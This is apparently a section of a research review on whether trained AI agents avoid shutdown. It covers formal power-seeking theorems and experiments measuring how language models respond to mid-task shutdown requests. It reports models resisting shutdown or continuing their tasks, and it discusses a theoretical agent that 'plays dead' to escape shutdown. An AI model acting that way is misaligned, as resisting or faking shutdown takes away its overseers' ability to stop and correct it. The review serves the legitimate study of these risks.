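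In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that trained agents can be very different from optimal ones. He held that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal above everything else. He also thought it was a mistake to read a reward as a measure of how good an outcome is, because a reward acts by changing the network. If engineers reward a robot for putting rubbish away, training strengthens whatever led the robot to notice the rubbish, go to it and pick it up. The robot may end up with tidying habits and no interest in reward.

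A small calculation shows how a reward can fail to produce the behaviour it favours. Suppose a policy ends the run with probability p, and training adjusts the log-odds of ending, log(p/(1 − p)). A standard policy-gradient method, which nudges a policy towards higher expected reward, changes the log-odds on average in proportion to

p × (1 − p) × (reward for ending − reward for carrying on).

If carrying on earns more reward than ending the run, training makes the agent less likely to end it. But the log-odds of ending change about 25 times more slowly for an agent that ends 99% of its runs than for one that ends half of them, and about 250 times more slowly at 99.9%. At 100% they don't change at all, however large the reward for carrying on, because the agent never receives it.

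Turner used to argue that an intelligent agent will probably avoid shutdown, because most reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal and an intelligent agent does what is optimal for its reward function. He has since given up the second premise. The first is still a theorem, and Turner still thinks it is informative about agents that plan with goals of their own. If an agent assigns values to outcomes and chooses its plans accordingly, most ways of assigning those values favour plans that keep options open. But we can't infer those values from the reward function, so predicting whether a trained agent will avoid shutdown requires a separate account of which goals training produces.

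When a critic told Turner that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, he defended them as a simplification that later work could build on. He has since written that he was very wrong to disagree, and that ignoring the point made his work much less influential. He also added a warning about reward and goals to a later version of the 2021 paper.

His argument makes episode-ending agents harder to interpret. An agent may end its runs even though its reward favours continuing, as the undertrained wolf did. And an agent whose reward does favour ending may have learned only how to lose one particular game, so it might not seek an off-switch elsewhere.

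### Procedures that can be retargeted

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns the probabilities of various outcomes. The procedure could be perfect planning, a random choice or an entire training run.

Such a procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed permutation of its settings makes B more likely than A whenever the original setting makes A more likely than B.

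The proof generalises the earlier swapping argument. Suppose n permutations each have this effect, and no two ever produce the same new setting. If m settings in an orbit favour A, each permutation turns them into m different settings that favour B. These n groups do not overlap, so at least n × m settings in the orbit favour B. Turner and colleagues had asked in 2021 whether more permutations guarantee a stronger tendency, and this result shows that they do.

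Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the definition with a Pac-Man who can reach one of three terminal states: being killed by a nearby ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. If these outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six settings.

| Procedure | Settings that favour death | Settings that favour survival | Retargetable from death to survival? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
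| Pick the outcome with the highest value | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | yes |
| Pick the outcome with the lowest value | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | yes |
| Pick an outcome at random | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | yes |
| Take a number from 1 to 6 and die only if it is 1 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | yes |
| Always die | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | no |

Agents tend to survive because there are two ways to survive and one way to die. This tendency does not depend on choosing well, since an agent that picks the worst outcome survives as often as one that picks the best.

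The theorem does not cover the procedure that always dies, because no setting makes it survive and so no permutation can lead to one that does. The random procedure also ignores the setting, but it is not excluded, because it never favours death and so meets the definition trivially.

One of the imitation learners in *DERAIL*, Justin Fu's version of GAIL, behaved much like the procedure that always dies. It ended the episode whether its expert had ended it or carried on. If we treat the expert's demonstrations as the setting, changing them did not retarget the program.

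Turner and Tadepalli also require that the procedure could receive each permuted setting. As with the original theorems, the zero-reward convention usually rules out the swaps that the proof needs.

Retargetability can even favour death if it applies to actions instead of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli describe the start of Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose it will die unless it goes down. An agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will pick one of the other four actions under at least four times as many settings as it will pick down, so it tends to die. An agent that planned for distant outcomes would tend to survive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

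"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" argues that better training methods tend to be more retargetable over outcomes. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms could not get it to go there. Go-Explore, an algorithm built for thorough exploration, can find items throughout the level, so changing their rewards should change where the agent ends up.

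If that is right, better training should mean that fewer agents end their episodes when continuing would earn more reward, and that more agents learn to end them reliably when ending is optimal, as Kobayashi's simulated pendulums seem to have done. Turner and Tadepalli go further and speculate that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power in the real world for most settings of the reward function. "Most" still refers to a count of permutations here, so the earlier doubts about whether such counts predict anything also apply to this forecast.

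### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) start from the objection that training does not pick goals from the set of all possible rewards. They define a training-compatible goal as a reward function under which everything the agent did in training was optimal. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals, each with equal probability.

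Their example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour was equally consistent with a goal of getting the coin and a goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It has never visited any of the states it can now reach, including the shutdown state. Rearranging the rewards of these states doesn't change what was optimal in training, so if a goal is training-compatible, every such rearrangement of it is too.

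Suppose a new CoinRun level contains an off-switch and nine ledges. The agent can reach the off-switch or any ledge in one step, and it can stand on a ledge forever. One of these ten states has a reward of 10, the others have a reward of 1, and the discount rate γ is 0.8. Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutting down only once, whereas in the 2021 theorems the agent receives a terminal state's reward at every step.

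| State with the reward of 10 | Value of shutting down | Value of the best ledge | Optimal choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The off-switch (one arrangement) | 8 | 4 | shut down |
| One of the ledges (nine arrangements) | 0.8 | 40 | carry on |

If all ten arrangements are equally likely, the agent has a 90% chance of avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar put the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown at n/(n + 1) or more when there are n suitable places to stay. At γ = 0.95, the agent in this example should avoid shutdown under all ten arrangements, because even a ledge with a reward of 1 is worth 19 and shutting down is worth at most 9.5.

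A place is suitable if the agent can expect more than one discounted visit to it. A ledge 20 steps away gives 0.07 discounted visits at γ = 0.8 but 7.5 at γ = 0.95, so the result is stronger for patient agents. All rewards must also be zero or positive, and at least some of the new states must have a positive reward. If every new state has a reward of zero, all the agent's choices tie and swapping the rewards changes nothing.

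### An agent that learned to stop

An agent that loses a point at every step of its training may learn to end each episode at once. If its goal is to avoid losing points, its rewards are negative and the theorem does not apply. But its behaviour also fits a goal that gives a large reward for ending the episode and zero for everything else, and that goal satisfies the theorem's condition on rewards.

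But the agent has already reached the end of an episode many times. If the off-switch leads to that same state, training has fixed that state's reward relative to the alternatives. Swapping that reward with a ledge's could make the agent's behaviour in training suboptimal. The swapped goal would then no longer be training-compatible, and the proof would fail.

If the new off-switch instead leads to a terminal state the agent has never seen, the theorem can apply, and with nine ledges it still gives at least a 90% chance of avoiding shutdown. An agent that ended every training episode as fast as it could would therefore be no more likely to press the new switch than one that had always tried to survive. This is hard to believe, and it follows from assuming that training doesn't affect the rewards of unfamiliar states.

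Other episode-ending agents violate different assumptions of the theorem. The Road Runner agent dies to return to a part of the game it knows well, but the theorem requires that no familiar state be reachable. The wolf could have earned more by hunting, so its behaviour in training was not optimal for the reward its designers wrote, and the wolf may not have had a goal at all. Krakovna and Kramar's result neither predicts nor contradicts these cases.

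Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a more general objection to treating all training-compatible goals as equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal would leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they had never been in that situation before. But if all training-compatible goals were equally likely, an artificial agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be at least as likely to steal the albino snake as to leave it. Thorstad argues that today's leading systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases fairly reliably.

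The objection is strong against the assumption of equal probabilities, but the result would still hold if the probabilities were somewhat uneven. With nine ledges, the goal that favours shutdown would have to be nine times as likely as each of the others for the agent to be as likely to shut down as to carry on, and 81 times as likely for a 90% chance of shutdown. Training might well achieve this if it included many varied shutdown requests. The language models trained for neutrality applied some of what they had learned to a new kind of prompt, which the equal-probability assumption gives no reason to expect. Thorstad agrees that training with too few shutdown requests could be a real problem, but says that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem does not establish this.

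### Small changes and playing dead

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will still do so in a slightly different one. They suppose that every policy within ε of optimal shuts down within N steps on average, wherever the agent starts. Then, in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down within N + 1 steps on average. This holds only if no other state in the new environment closely resembles the shutdown state.

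For example, suppose an agent loses one point at every step, can stop whenever it likes, and has γ = 0.9. Stopping at once is worth −1. To stay within one point of that, a policy must stop with probability at least 44% at each step, so it takes at most 2.25 steps on average. N = 3 is therefore enough. After a small enough change to the environment, every policy within half a point of optimal still stops within four steps on average.

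The theorem requires all near-optimal policies to stop from every state, so it doesn't cover every agent for which ending the episode is optimal. In the earlier example, an agent in the Maze should quit if the prize is hard enough to find, but one that starts in the Prize should stay there forever. The theorem fits the ideal agent with negative rewards, which Gunter and colleagues mention as a possible starting point.

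Their counterexample without the last condition includes a state in which the agent "plays dead". This state looks almost exactly like shutdown, but the agent can leave it. Suppose the agent earns 0.001 per step there and has a 0.1% chance at each step of returning to a state worth 5. At γ = 0.9, playing dead is worth about 0.055, while shutdown is worth 0. An optimal agent therefore lies still for about 1,000 steps on average and then resumes acting.

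Gunter and colleagues describe this as deceptive behaviour. But the agent never refuses a genuine shutdown, because in their construction every route that used to lead to the shutdown state now leads to the imitation. A designer could read the example as a warning about off-switches that don't fully work.

A guarantee that the agent will eventually stop is also fairly weak. Gunter and colleagues point out that any environment meets their definition if every step carries a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown, since the agent then stops within a million steps on average. Before then, it could still do harm or resist shutdown. The changes the theorem tolerates may also be too small to matter in practice.

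Gunter and colleagues prove a separate result for language models that does not assume the model is near-optimal or has a reward function. They treat the model's internal representation of a text as a state and each piece of text it produces as an action. Since small changes to the representation produce only small changes in the output probabilities, they can bound how quickly the chance of shutdown falls as the inputs move away from those used in testing. This bound may again cover only very small changes.

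### Asking language models to stop

Recent experiments measure how language models respond to shutdown requests during a task. For ShutdownMod, Biyani and colleagues cut off recordings of AI agents at work partway through, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to respond. Some requests were plain orders to stop, and others mentioned a production emergency or a nearly exhausted budget. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator.

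They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs from real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. Six wordings and ten positions per task made 63,000 tests in total. They also ran a smaller set without the signature check, collecting 300 responses per model on each of the two benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of responses that did not comply.

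| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
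| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0 |

With the check available, four of the models almost always complied. Qwen's rate differed thirteenfold between two collections of programming tasks, so good behaviour in one setting did not reliably predict good behaviour in another. Without the check, in most non-compliant responses the model continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay.

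Much of this non-compliance had little to do with a preference for continuing to run. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, and most of these came from Qwen. Qwen's non-compliance rate fell from 21.6% for requests early in a recording to 2.9% for late ones, largely because it expressed suspicion less often. On SWE-chat, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which may have been a mix-up.

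Other responses fit Bostrom's thesis better, because continuing to run was useful for the goal the prompt had given the model. Between 26% and 34% of the non-compliant responses in each collection put the task first or said it was nearly finished. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, and claims to be nearly finished also became more common. After a warning about its budget, Kimi reasoned that it had to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

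Doubts about authority can't explain all of the non-compliance, because 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. These responses were rare, occurring in about 180 of the 21,000 SWE-chat tests.

Some models also stopped when they should have carried on. Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised shutdown messages in files and query results that the models read while working. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 tests, Grok in 15, Fable in one and Qwen in none. These stops are hard to reconcile with a strong general drive to keep going, although the models may have mistaken the messages for orders.

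The tests have limits. Two other language models judged the benchmark conversations very likely to be tests, although they found the SWE-chat ones harder to recognise. The experiment also measured only how models respond to a request, so a model that manipulated its operator into never making one would get a perfect score.

### What the shutdown tests can support

Thorstad assessed the earlier evidence a few months before ShutdownMod appeared. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too. But he doubts the evidence shows that they would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

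His main example is the Palisade tests mentioned earlier, in which models solved maths problems until they received a message that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. When the models were told that this instruction took priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

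In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that they were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. A model acting to preserve itself should have kept resisting when given this reason, so the original resistance looks more like an attempt to finish the maths problems.

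Thorstad compares such models to his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting off the ground when left alone but prefers to obey when told to drop it. In the same way, an agent might generally prefer to carry on but prefer to stop when asked. A request may also be evidence that carrying on would do harm. An argument that shows only the general preference therefore does not show that the agent will disobey.

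He also complained that the Palisade evidence came from a single task and that the problem lay largely with a single model. ShutdownMod partly answers this, since it covered three collections of tasks and found non-compliance in several models. But it supports his view that clear requests matter, because non-compliance was usually much lower when models could check the source. Its tasks were ordinary programming jobs, so it does not address his question about catastrophes.

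None of these experiments tests the power-seeking theorems, which compare different reward functions in the same environment. The experiments gave already-trained models tasks in which carrying on usually helped. They do test the behaviour that the theorems were meant to explain, but only for goals given in a prompt. Biyani and colleagues note that a model pursuing a goal it had acquired in training might resist more.

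A closer test would vary the goal. Researchers could give a model three possible outcomes, one of which is immediate shutdown, and assign them scores of 10, 5 and 0 in all six orders. A model that followed the scores would shut down in two cases and carry on in four. If it carried on in all six, it would have a preference for running that the number of outcomes doesn't explain. If it shut down in all six, it would be like the Pac-Man procedure that always dies. To test the claim about training, researchers would have to train separate agents on each of the six reward functions, which would take little compute in an environment with only a few states.
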